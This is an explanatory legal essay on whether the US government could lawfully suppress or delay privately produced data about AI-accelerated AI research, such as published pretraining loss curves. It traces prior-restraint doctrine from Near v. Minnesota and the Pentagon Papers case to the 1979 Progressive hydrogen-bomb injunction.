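# First Amendment limits on US government control of privately generated information about AI research

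## The information at stake and the legal terms

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts apply it to scientific and technical writing. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), their employees and outside researchers regularly publish facts about how fast the field is moving, including how much of the speed comes from AI systems that help build their own successors. Officials may want to delay the release of some of these facts or keep them secret, even when the government had no part in producing them. Whether they legally can depends on the kind of material, who publishes it and the form of the restriction.

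"Research acceleration information" here means facts, measurements or methods that show how much, or how, AI speeds up AI research and development. It is privately generated if a person or company produced it without government data, funding, contracts or access.

### What the laboratories published in autumn 2026

On November 22, 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a record that developers normally keep to themselves. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reported how well the company's successive models had done in pretraining. This is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The yardstick is the loss, or average prediction error. For a test text of N tokens it is

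L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, so "log-perplexity", the quantity OpenAI plotted, is another name for the loss. Lower is better.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for the newest model. A perplexity of 2.1 means the model is roughly as uncertain about each next token as if it were choosing among 2.1 equally likely options. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70.

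Two days later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used only the numbers OpenAI had made public to calculate how much faster the loss was falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published scores of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had held back from training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate but less than eight months at the later one.

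The meaning of the bend is disputed. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argued in *gw's Shortform* that widely known facts explain most of it: OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. The writer Mowshowitz (2026) relayed a concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. He doubted this, but noted that the test sample was small and that OpenAI had changed how it splits text into tokens along the way. A loss curve therefore shows how fast models are improving, but readers can only infer from it how much of the improvement AI itself caused.

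Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had addressed the question of cause directly in October. Its safety and security report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant "end-to-end" acceleration of AI research and development, although some components of the work were becoming automated while humans remained involved. By the end of November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was describing recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help scientists to design, train and debug their successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, since AI could contribute heavily to recent models without speeding up the whole research process, but a reader who saw only one would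 get a very different picture from a reader who saw only the other.

On December 4, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, responded to Pachocki's loss curve by publishing the company's own in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He observed that laboratories rarely share such data. Anthropic had earlier disclosed a more direct indicator, that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions, this figure implies coding agents alone make the company's individual researchers more than twice as productive.

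### Reasons for secrecy and for publication

Competition is the most obvious reason to keep such figures secret, and Pachocki conceded that publication gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". A government would be concerned mainly with foreign competitors, and even a curve that reveals no techniques can be useful to them. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) took OpenAI's chart as evidence that pretraining still yields gains. A foreign laboratory that had doubted this could shift more of its computing budget to pretraining.

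Security officials might also worry about timing. If the later slope in METR's calculation held, a developer at a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.70 in under five months. An adversary could therefore use the curve as a rough timetable, though it is extrapolated from a short run of recent models. Officials might also fear public alarm. gw complained that METR's main plot was "clickbaity" and that many people would not read the details, and an official might make the same complaint about its effect on voters or markets. This is much the weakest of the three legal justifications, because American courts rarely accept the fear that people will react badly to true information as a reason for suppressing it.

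The argument for publication is that it allows oversight. Pachocki released the figures to support "pacing", the idea that developers should agree on limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Nobody outside a company can check whether it is keeping to such a limit without measurements. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped that other companies would release similar figures, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to do so. The disclosure also exposed the proposal to criticism. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) used OpenAI's graph to argue that a perplexity limit would be good but worse than other ways of slowing development, partly because developers could game it. Kaplan pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training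 that teaches models to solve problems and write code.

A government could demand the figures for its own use and also object to their publication. These raise separate legal questions. A duty to report the figures to an agency compels speech, which the First Amendment also limits, but it leaves the company free to share them with anyone else.

### Measurements, methods, code and weights

People often confuse four kinds of material in public debate. A progress measurement is a result, such as a speed-up, a loss curve or the share of code that AI wrote, without instructions for reproducing it. A method is the information a skilled reader needs to obtain the result. Training code is the program that carries out the method. People write and read it as source code, and the machine runs it as object code. Model weights are the numbers learned in training. Together with the architecture (the design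 of the network), they make up a working AI model.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, involves all four kinds of information. The record time is a progress measurement, an explanation of the trick that saved the time is a method, the script is training code, and the numbers inside the trained network are its weights. In April 2026, METR used the contest to study research acceleration by separating human contributions from those of AI agents.

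At the scale of OpenAI or Google, these kinds of information differ greatly in how much work they save a rival. A rival with the loss curve knows that a result is attainable but must still find out how. A rival with a written method can skip that search but may still need months of engineering and a great deal of computing power. Training code removes much of the engineering, and weights remove nearly all the work, since whoever holds them can run the model without training it. Weights also convey almost nothing to a person who looks at them, which is one reason lawyers disagree about whether weights, or even code, count as speech.

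Readers can nevertheless learn more from measurements than their publishers intend. Mowshowitz concluded from OpenAI's chart that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 had come almost entirely from the later stages of training and from reasoning models. Another LessWrong commenter, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, studied a METR graph that identified some of Anthropic's models only by number, and inferred from matching dates that certain entries were versions of models already public. Such inferences help a rival decide where to look, but they fall well short of instructions. A government that wanted to treat a measurement as a method would have to explain what a reader could do with it.

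### Four people who might publish the same fact

Suppose Anthropic had kept its eightfold coding figure confidential. The company could later announce it, an engineer could leak it, an outside researcher could estimate it from public evidence, or a journalist could print what the engineer said. These speakers would be in different legal positions even though they disclosed the same number.

The company controls its own information and has free-speech rights as a corporation, but it is vulnerable to government pressure because it may want government contracts, permits or export licences. The employee has usually signed a confidentiality agreement and may also face a claim under trade secret law, which protects commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The journalist has made no such promise to the company. In most respects the First Amendment gives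 the institutional press the same protection as any other speaker, so the journalist's advantage over the employee comes mainly from not having broken a duty.

An outside researcher's obligations to a company can depend on how the researcher got the information. Kwa used a figure that Anthropic had already published, and had no obligation to the company for using it. A researcher who receives internal data after agreeing to keep it confidential is closer to an employee.

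### The First Amendment and state action

The First Amendment begins with the words "Congress shall make no law", and it protects both speakers and the press from laws that would restrict what they say or print. Courts have long applied it to the whole federal government, including the president, the agencies and the courts themselves, and to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. The protection has exceptions, including fraud, so a company that faked a loss curve to deceive investors could not use the amendment as a defense.

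The First Amendment restrains only the government, so a claim under it requires state action, meaning conduct attributable to government. dprkay remarked that METR lacked permission to share nearly all of the data behind its graph of Anthropic's models. If Anthropic imposed that restriction in return for access, the public may have lost something valuable, but nobody's First Amendment rights were at issue. An order from a federal agency to withhold the same data would be state action. An intermediate case is a company that keeps quiet after a telephone call from an official. The outcome then depends on whether the official coerced the company or merely tried to persuade it.

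### Content-based rules and the two levels of scrutiny

When state action restricts speech, a court asks what triggers the restriction. A content-based rule applies because of what the speaker communicates. A statute forbidding anyone to publish pretraining loss figures would be content-based, since an official would have to read a document to know whether the statute covered it. A limit on a data centre's electricity use does not depend on speech, even if it leaves a laboratory with fewer results to report.

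Most content-based rules face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that it has a compelling interest and that the rule is the least restrictive means of pursuing it. Few rules survive this test. National security is a compelling interest in the abstract, so the parties usually argue about whether the particular publication would really do the harm and whether a narrower measure would prevent it. If the government banned all research acceleration information, challengers would argue that it could have restricted only methods.

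Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny, and it applies to rules that affect speech without being aimed at its content. The government's interest need only be important, and the rule must not burden much more speech than necessary. For example, a rule might require developers to store the weights of powerful models on secure servers to prevent theft. If weights are speech, the government would argue for intermediate scrutiny because the rule concerns what a stolen model can do, regardless of what it expresses. The developer would reply that strict scrutiny should apply because the rule singles out certain information. Much First Amendment litigation is about which test applies, because that often decides the case.

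### Prior restraint and subsequent punishment

A prior restraint is a government order or rule that forbids speech before it happens. It is usually an injunction, which is a court order backed by penalties for disobedience, or a requirement to obtain a licence before publishing. Subsequent punishment is a criminal or civil penalty that follows publication. The Supreme Court presumes that prior restraints are unconstitutional. It most famously applied this presumption in 1971, when it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

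An order not to publish is more worrying than a prison sentence for publishing, because of both procedure and time. Someone prosecuted after publishing can argue in defence that the law violates the First Amendment, and goes free if the argument succeeds. But someone who defies an injunction can usually be held in contempt even if a higher court later finds the injunction unconstitutional, so the safe course is to stay silent and appeal. That takes time. METR analysed OpenAI's figures within two days, and Anthropic answered with its own within two weeks. An order delaying Pachocki's post by a month would have prevented that whole exchange, whatever a court eventually decided.

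The categories overlap in practice. A statute that makes it a crime to publish without a licence imposes a prior restraint and also punishes those who violate it. A credible threat of prosecution can silence a cautious company as effectively as an injunction.

### How much weight a ruling carries

Most federal cases begin in a district court, usually before a single judge. The judge's decision settles the dispute between the parties. Other judges may find the reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it, even in the same courthouse. Many of the rulings that make news are preliminary injunctions, in which the judge estimates who is likely to win and preserves the existing situation until a full hearing. A preliminary injunction protects the company that obtains it in the meantime, but it doesn't finally resolve the case.

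The losing side can appeal to a federal court of appeals, where three judges normally hear the case. The court's published opinions are binding precedent within its circuit, the region it covers. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, which is in the Ninth Circuit. A federal trial judge there must follow the Ninth Circuit's published opinions but does not have to follow those of the appeals court in New York.

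Only the Supreme Court's precedents bind every court in the country, and only the rule that the majority needed to decide the case is binding. Passing remarks and the separate opinions of individual justices can influence later judges but don't bind them. A ruling can also lose its binding force if the court withdraws its opinion to rehear the case, or if the government drops the case before an appeal is over. Several of the best-known cases on technical information ended in this way.

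## Prior restraint and the Pentagon Papers test

The presumption against prior restraints has English roots. English printers once needed an official's licence to publish. After that system ended, the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone defined press freedom as freedom from restraint before publication, but accepted that the state could punish unlawful material afterwards. American courts now limit many of those punishments too, but they still treat an order forbidding publication as the more serious intrusion.

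### *Near v. Minnesota* and the troopship exception

A Minnesota law of 1925 allowed judges to shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. Two years later, a county attorney used it against *The Saturday Press* of Minneapolis, which had accused the police chief of graft and of dealings with gangsters in articles that also contained much antisemitic abuse. A judge permanently barred the publishers from producing any such paper under any name. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), excerpted in Open Casebook's *III. Prior Restraints*. The law had let a publisher stay in business only if he convinced a judge that his charges were true and that he had printed them with good motives. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes called this "the essence of censorship", and officials who felt wronged could still sue for libel.

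The vote was 5 to 4. According to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, the dissenters thought that "prior restraint" meant a duty to get an executive official's approval before publishing, which a judge's injunction did not impose. The majority saw no practical difference, since an editor who wanted to avoid punishment for contempt would have to clear each issue with the judge.

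Hughes accepted that the protection has limits. He wrote that no one would question that a government at war could stop the publication of the sailing dates of troop transports or the number and location of troops. He also left room for controls on obscenity and on incitement to violence. None of these exceptions applied to a Minneapolis scandal sheet, so his remarks about them were not part of the ruling, but the troopship became the standard example of a secret that a court may protect by injunction. A sailing date is a single precise fact, an enemy submarine can act on it at once, and a later lawsuit cannot undo the deaths. Few publications are so directly dangerous. A rival who reads OpenAI's loss curve, for example, still has to find money, chips and engineers before the knowledge does any harm.

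The Supreme Court gave its fullest explanation of why prior restraints are worse than later punishment in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), a later case about a murder trial. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the Court that a criminal penalty or libel judgment takes full effect only after the appeals are over, while a prior restraint takes effect immediately. The threat of punishment "chills" speech, he wrote, and a prior restraint "freezes" it. In *In the Matter of Application to Adjudge the Providence Journal Company* (1986), a ruling by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, Judge John Minor Wisdom added that a judge asked for such an order must assess the speech in the abstract, before it has had any effect, and often without a full hearing.

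The contrast between prior restraint and later punishment can be overdrawn. An injunction usually names particular people and documents, while a vague criminal law may frighten thousands of speakers unknown to prosecutors. A company might even prefer a quick ruling to the risk of prison for its managers. Burger's argument is most convincing for timely information. He noted that delays imposed by the government differ from those editors choose themselves.

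### Seventeen days in June 1971

In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered a history of how the United States had become involved in Vietnam. According to the American Institute in Taiwan's *Introduction to the Court Opinion*, 36 people spent more than a year on it and filled 47 volumes, with about 3,000 pages of analysis and 4,000 pages of documents. One of the 36, Daniel Ellsberg, turned against the war. In October 1969 he began photocopying the top-secret study at night at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and in early 1971 he took it to Neil Sheehan, a reporter at *The New York Times*.

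The *Times* published its first article on Sunday, June 13, 1971. On Monday night Attorney General John Mitchell sent a telegram asking the paper to stop. It refused, the government sued, and a federal judge in New York ordered a temporary halt. Ellsberg then supplied *The Washington Post*, which began publishing on Friday, June 18, and the government soon sued it too. According to Open Casebook, Ellsberg went on to give copies to nearly two dozen newspapers during the litigation.

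Judge Murray Gurfein heard the *Times* case on June 18 and ruled for the paper a day later. On June 21 Judge Gerhard Gesell opened the *Post* hearing at 8 a.m. and ruled for that paper before 5 p.m. Two appeals courts heard the cases on June 22 and ruled the next day. The Washington court sided with the *Post*, while the New York court sent the *Times* case back for more hearings on specific documents. The Supreme Court took both cases on June 25 and kept restraints in place in the meantime. It received the written briefs less than two hours before oral argument on June 26. On June 30 it ruled for the newspapers, 6 to 3.

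The U.S. Supreme Court's unsigned opinion in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971) is only three paragraphs long. The Court repeated that every prior restraint faces a heavy presumption against its validity and that the government carries a heavy burden of justifying it. It agreed with both trial judges and the appeals court in Washington that the government had not met that burden. The Court did not explain what would have met it, so lawyers have to look for an answer in the separate opinions that each of the nine justices wrote.

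### The six justices in the majority

Justice Hugo Black, joined by William O. Douglas, thought that no court could ever forbid the publication of news. He read the words "no law" in the First Amendment literally and considered "security" too vague an idea to override them. Douglas, joined by Black, also argued that the government was relying on a section of the Espionage Act, the main federal law on defence secrets, that did not cover publication. The section punishes anyone who "communicates" certain information, but Congress had left out the word "publishes", which it used in three neighbouring sections. Douglas also pointed out that the papers were history, with nothing in them more recent than 1968.

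Justice William Brennan did not go quite so far. The government had argued throughout that publication "could" or "might" harm the nation, and he replied that the First Amendment allows no restraint based on surmise. The government would have to prove that publication must inevitably, directly and immediately cause an event comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. He applied this standard even to orders lasting a few days, so he concluded that every restraint in the two cases had been unconstitutional. He considered the possibility that the government might be justified in suppressing information in peacetime if it would set off a nuclear holocaust, but the government had not alleged that publication would cause anything like that.

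Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Byron White, was much more sympathetic to the government. He believed that the president needs secrecy in defence and diplomacy, and that the executive must protect it mainly through rules for its own staff. Such rules are of little use against a private laboratory that publishes its own measurements. Stewart was convinced that the executive was right that some of the documents should not be published. But he voted against the injunction because he could not say that disclosing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

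White, joined by Stewart, was confident that publication would do substantial damage, but he still refused the injunction. One of his reasons was the government's proposed standard, which would allow an injunction whenever the government convinced a judge of a "grave and irreparable" danger. Because the evidence would stay under seal, he argued, a ruling under this standard would give other courts very little guidance.

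White then warned the newspapers that they could still be prosecuted even though the government had failed to justify an injunction. He would have "no difficulty" upholding convictions on facts too weak to support a prior restraint. The dissenters Burger and Harry Blackmun broadly agreed with him on this point, so four of the nine justices, counting Stewart, signed or endorsed some version of the warning, though none of them decided that the newspapers had committed a crime.

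Justice Thurgood Marshall thought the case depended on which branch of government makes the law. In 1917 Congress had rejected a proposal to let the president ban the publication of defence information by proclamation. In 1957 a government commission recommended making it a crime for anyone to disclose secret documents willfully, and Congress rejected that too. Marshall thought judges would overstep their role if they used their contempt power to forbid conduct that Congress had declined to forbid.

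### The dissents on haste and deference

Burger complained that no judge in either case knew all the facts. He noted that the *Times* had kept the documents for three to four months while it prepared its articles, and then insisted that the courts decide within days. He would have let the trial in New York finish and barred the *Post* from publishing the documents in the meantime.

Justice John Marshall Harlan, joined by Burger and Blackmun, proposed the rule most favourable to the government. A judge could ask whether the subject fell within the president's power over foreign relations, and could require the head of the department concerned, such as the secretary of defense, to decide personally that disclosure would irreparably harm national security. Harlan thought judges should not go further and reassess the danger themselves. Under his approach, a signed statement from a cabinet member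 might settle a dispute over a technical paper.

Blackmun wanted courts to weigh the press's broad right to print against the government's "very narrow right" to prevent it, under standards he said did not yet exist. He also feared that publication might lead to soldiers' deaths and prolong the war.

### Which test controls

Lawyers usually call Stewart's sentence about direct, immediate and irreparable damage the Pentagon Papers test because a government that satisfied Stewart and White could have hoped for five votes. Three dissenters would have allowed the restraints to continue, while Black and Douglas would have rejected any injunction and Brennan almost any. The trial judge in *United States v. Progressive*, the 1979 hydrogen bomb case, judged the government's evidence by Stewart and White's standard, and the First Circuit quoted that standard in 1986.

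Stewart's sentence nevertheless has less authority than this usage suggests. Only two justices signed it. When a majority agrees on the result but not on the reasons, courts normally follow the narrowest ground that supports the result, under *Marks v. United States* (1977). That rule is hard to apply here because neither Stewart's ground nor Marshall's is a narrower version of the other. Stewart asked how certain and how severe the harm was, while Marshall asked whether Congress had given the executive the power it claimed. Burger, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court five years later, said the 1971 decision "simply concluded" that the government had not met its heavy burden, and he did not adopt Stewart's wording.

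Stewart's sentence is also narrower than people tend to assume, because it explains why the government lost without promising an injunction to a government that could prove such damage. Even with that proof, the First Circuit panel required the party seeking an order to show that the order would work and that no less extreme measure was available. The safest reading is that Stewart set a minimum for cases in which the executive acts without a statute. A developer could cite his standard with some confidence against a president who relied on inherent authority alone, but with less confidence against an act of Congress.

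### *Nebraska Press* and the weighing of uncertain harm

On October 18, 1975, police found six members of one family murdered in Sutherland, Nebraska, a town of about 850 people. A judge restricted pretrial reporting to protect the suspect's right to an impartial jury. The state's supreme court narrowed the order, but it still barred the press from reporting confessions and any other facts "strongly implicative" of the suspect.

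The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Nebraska Press*. Burger began with appeals judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a court must ask whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justifies as much restriction of speech as is needed to avoid it. He then examined three things: the nature and extent of the publicity, whether milder measures would reduce its effects, and how well the order would work. The precise terms of the order also mattered.

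Burger agreed that publicity might damage the trial, but he considered the judge's prediction about the jurors speculative. The state courts had not found that other measures would fail. They could have moved or postponed the trial, questioned the jurors closely about what they had read, or kept them away from the news after swearing them in. Burger also doubted that the order would achieve much, because a Nebraska court had limited power over publishers elsewhere and rumours would spread through such a small town even without news reports. Finally, the ban on "implicative" facts was too vague, and no court could forbid reports of what witnesses had already said in open court.

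Some Supreme Court justices wanted a stricter rule. In separate opinions, Brennan, joined by Stewart and Marshall, would have forbidden all such orders as a means of securing a fair trial, and White had "grave doubt" that one could ever be justified.

White was already concerned in 1971 that an order against two newspapers could do little good, because so many people had copies of the Vietnam study. A government that wants to suppress a chart faces the same problem. Once a laboratory has posted its figures, anyone can copy them, and an American court has little power over a website abroad. An order issued before the first release is more likely to work, but officials may not yet know what the company is about to publish.

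Hand's formula and Stewart's standard can also lead to different results. Suppose a publication had a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to a disaster that would kill a million people. The expected loss is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 lives, which might seem to justify a severe restriction under Hand's formula. Under Stewart's standard, the government would lose because a disaster that unlikely would not "surely" happen. Officials who fear that faster AI research could end in catastrophe would prefer Hand's approach.

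Burger qualified the formula by also requiring the probability of harm to be shown with "the degree of certainty our cases on prior restraint require". This brings his test closer to Stewart's, though he never quantified the required certainty. If courts weighed small chances of enormous harms, the government could justify almost any restraint by describing a terrible enough outcome. Requiring certainty prevents that, but it also means a court might refuse to block a publication that really was dangerous.

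### The duty to obey an injunction

Under the collateral bar rule, a person must obey even an unconstitutional injunction and cannot attack the order itself when on trial for contempt. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, cites *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947) as an example. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld contempt convictions for defying an anti-strike injunction, although the defendants argued that the trial court had no jurisdiction to issue it.

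The rule had harsh results in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967). On April 10, 1963, an Alabama judge forbade civil rights campaigners, including Martin Luther King Jr., to hold mass marches without a city permit. They denounced the order as "raw tyranny" and marched on Good Friday and Easter Sunday without asking a court to lift it. The judge sentenced each to five days in jail and a $50 fine. The Supreme Court upheld the sentences, although it conceded that the injunction and the permit ordinance raised substantial constitutional questions. Two years later, the Court reversed the conviction of one of the same men, Fred Shuttlesworth, for breaking the ordinance in the Good Friday march, because he was allowed to challenge an ordinance, unlike an injunction, by disobeying it.

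Stewart wrote in his *Walker* opinion that the case might have come out differently if the injunction had been "transparently invalid", or if the marchers had gone to court first and met with delay. *The Providence Journal*, a Rhode Island newspaper, relied on the first of these possibilities in 1985. The FBI had released to the paper records of illegal eavesdropping on a reputed organised crime figure, and a federal judge temporarily barred the *Journal* from publishing them. The paper printed an article based on the records the next day. The judge fined it $100,000 and gave its editor, Charles Hauser, a suspended sentence of 18 months.

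Three appeals judges reversed the convictions because they found the order transparently invalid. The full First Circuit then added a condition (*In the Matter of Application to Adjudge the Providence Journal Company*, 1987). A publisher must first try in good faith to get emergency relief from the appeals court, and may defy the order and publish only if it cannot get a decision in time. The judges admitted that this condition was technically dictum, a remark that did not decide the case before them. The Supreme Court resolved the case on procedural grounds in 1988. In his account, *Do they defiantly put themselves "above the law"?* (Indiana University), Hauser conceded that editors elsewhere would have to decide for themselves whether to risk punishment.

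Some state courts let a party challenge a court order after disobeying it. The press lawyer James Goodale, in *News Media And the Law*, described an Illinois appeals court that allowed a newspaper to do this with an order against certain editorials. OpenAI and Anthropic could not count on the same treatment from a federal court in San Francisco. An order the government supported with classified statements from senior officials would also rarely look frivolous when a judge signed it.

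### Whether a statute weakens the presumption

No statute authorised an injunction when the government tried to stop publication of the Pentagon Papers in 1971. Nobody knows how much that affected the Supreme Court's decision, but the answer would matter if Congress ever gave an agency power to seek orders against publishing AI research.

A statute would arguably help the government a good deal. White found that the government had not met its burden, "at least in the absence of" clear and suitably limited authority from Congress. Stewart wrote that if Congress passed a specific law allowing civil suits, the courts would have to decide whether it was constitutional and whether it applied to the facts. Marshall's objection would largely disappear, since judges would no longer be granting a power that Congress had withheld. Without those three votes, only Black, Douglas and Brennan would remain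 of the six-justice majority.

A statute could also lead to better decisions. Congress can hold hearings, take evidence from scientists and define a narrow class of dangerous information, whereas a judge hearing an emergency motion may have only a day to decide. White also noted that Congress already authorises some orders that restrict speech, such as those against unfair business practices and threats to workers. Marshall cited a wartime law that let federal courts issue injunctions against the unauthorised sketching of military installations.

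On the other side, the First Amendment names Congress, and it would be odd if Congress could loosen a restraint on itself by passing a law. *Near* directly supports this view, because the Court struck down an injunction that Minnesota's legislature had expressly authorised. Hughes quoted James Madison, who drafted the amendment, for the principle that the American press must be free from legislative as well as executive restraint. The unsigned 1971 opinion contains no exception for restraints that Congress has approved. White himself described his examples as "quite distinct", since the labour and trade orders bind private parties other than the press, and copyright injunctions enforce a private owner's rights.

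The second argument is better on principle, though the first describes the 1971 votes more accurately. A statute would remove the objection that the president was making law alone, and careful findings could strengthen the government's evidence. But the statute could not prove that a particular publication would do the harm Congress feared, so a court would still have to decide that. *Near* does not rule out every such law, since Hughes accepted that the government could block publication of military secrets. A statute would have the best chance of being upheld if it covered only precise technical details whose release would cause immediate harm. A law against publishing any measurement of AI progress would be much closer to the law that silenced *The Saturday Press*.

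## The 1979 hydrogen bomb case and information secret from birth

In March 1979 a federal judge in Milwaukee issued an injunction on national security grounds that stopped a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb by a writer who had never held a security clearance. The Supreme Court had refused to allow such an injunction against the press in 1971. *United States v. Progressive* is the closest American precedent for a government that wants to suppress technical facts it did not supply, but it is a weak one because no higher court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

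### Howard Morland's article

*The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors, Erwin Knoll and Samuel Day, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland for an article on nuclear secrecy. Morland had a degree in economics and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. For six months he visited weapons plants with the government's permission and interviewed employees, usually telling them what he was working on. He also read encyclopedia articles (Wilson, 2021, *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*), including one by Edward Teller, who had worked out the bomb's central idea with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam in 1951.

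Morland identified three concepts that the government considered the essential secret: separate stages, compression and "radiation coupling". He later wrote that voters had no idea what weapons their governments were developing, and that he meant to challenge both the justification for nuclear secrecy and its usefulness.

On February 27, 1979, the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. According to *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), officials replied that much of the article was legally secret and offered to help rewrite those passages. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer said it would publish unless the government promptly got a court order. The government sued the next day, and on March 9 Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication.

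### What the Atomic Energy Act makes secret

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government removes it. Most classified information becomes secret when an official decides to classify it, but Restricted Data is secret as soon as it exists, so lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified". It also doesn't have to belong to the government. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes both features as unique to Restricted Data.

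The Act makes it a crime to communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. In 1979 the maximum sentence was ten years in prison, or life if the person intended that result. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to commit the crime. But the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) reports that the Act does not forbid mere possession, and that officials conceded they could not make private citizens submit their work for clearance.

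Congress had considered a narrower rule. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft, in December 1945, would have let scientists share basic information freely, including "all results capable of accomplishment", and let the government restrict only the techniques for achieving those results. Applied to AI, that distinction would leave measurements of progress unrestricted but allow controls on methods. McMahon's committee abandoned the distinction in 1946, after news broke of Soviet atomic spying in Canada and the United States. Quist adds that it had proved difficult to draw.

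Congress never said plainly whether the law covered private work. In 1947 the attorney general saw "considerable indication" that it did, but he admitted difficulties and suggested adding the words "whatever the source or origin". Congress did not add them. The question hardly arose in the 1950s, because the companies that handled nuclear secrets had received them from the government under contracts that imposed its security rules.

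In the *Progressive* case, the government argued that Morland's original work could be Restricted Data, and that it could censor facts from public sources once a writer had combined them into something dangerous. Warren was receptive to the second argument. He cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph published in *Life* magazine, which few people could have done.

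The magazine relied on *United States v. Heine* (1945), an espionage case about a man who compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for Germany from magazines, catalogues and conversations. An appeals court held that the espionage law did not cover information that anyone could lawfully find and collate. The government's theory has the odd effect that more skilled analysts are more likely to produce analysis that counts as secret. METR also analyzed public information when it calculated a sevenfold acceleration from numbers that OpenAI had already published.

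### The evidence on both sides

Warren decided the case on affidavits (sworn written statements), without hearing the experts cross-examined. He also rejected a proposal for an expert panel to advise the court, because he thought it would only produce more conflicting opinions. Many of the most important affidavits were secret. Morland and the editors refused security clearances, which would have required them to sign nondisclosure agreements. Their lawyers accepted clearances and then could not tell their clients what was in the secret evidence.

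The secretaries of state and defense swore that publication would help hydrogen bombs spread. The government's most impressive witness was Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, who stated that the public literature did not reveal the concepts in the article and that he did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programmes knew them.

For the defence, Theodore Postol of Argonne National Laboratory said that any competent physicist could derive the information from Teller's article in the *Encyclopedia Americana*. Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the government's Livermore laboratory, also disputed the government's technical claims. A week after the injunction, Kidder sent Bethe a letter with documents he thought were directly relevant to the case. Bethe's university could not receive classified mail, so the two men exchanged secret letters when Bethe visited government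 sites. Morland (2002) published the correspondence after the government declassified it.

The magazine printed extracts from the affidavits in *The United States vs. The Progressive*. One expert wrote that the public material did not "compel the derivation" of all the essential principles, while another found nothing in the article that could not be derived from well-known physics. Both could have been right, because a competent scientist may be able to work out a fact that nobody outside the government has yet worked out. The Act does not say whether such a fact is public.

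On March 26 Warren said he would issue an injunction if necessary, but he first offered the parties mediation before two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge, and gave them until 2 p.m. to decide. The offer failed, and he issued the injunction. A newspaper report, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, called this the first time an American court had in effect censored the press.

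### The statute as authority for the injunction

Warren called the Act the "most vital difference" from the Pentagon Papers case, in which the government had no statute to rely on. He found the Act neither vague nor too broad, and he read "communicates" to include publishing in a magazine.

That is a natural reading of the word, but the magazine's lawyers had a good reply. Justice Byron White had left room in 1971 for restraints with "express and appropriately limited" authority from Congress. The lawyers argued that the Atomic Energy Act met neither condition, because it does not specifically prohibit publication and "all data" covers a student's new idea for a power reactor as well as a bomb design. The press lawyer Floyd Abrams later told the House committee that the government should have to prove the harm in each case, not just show that the information belonged to a restricted category.

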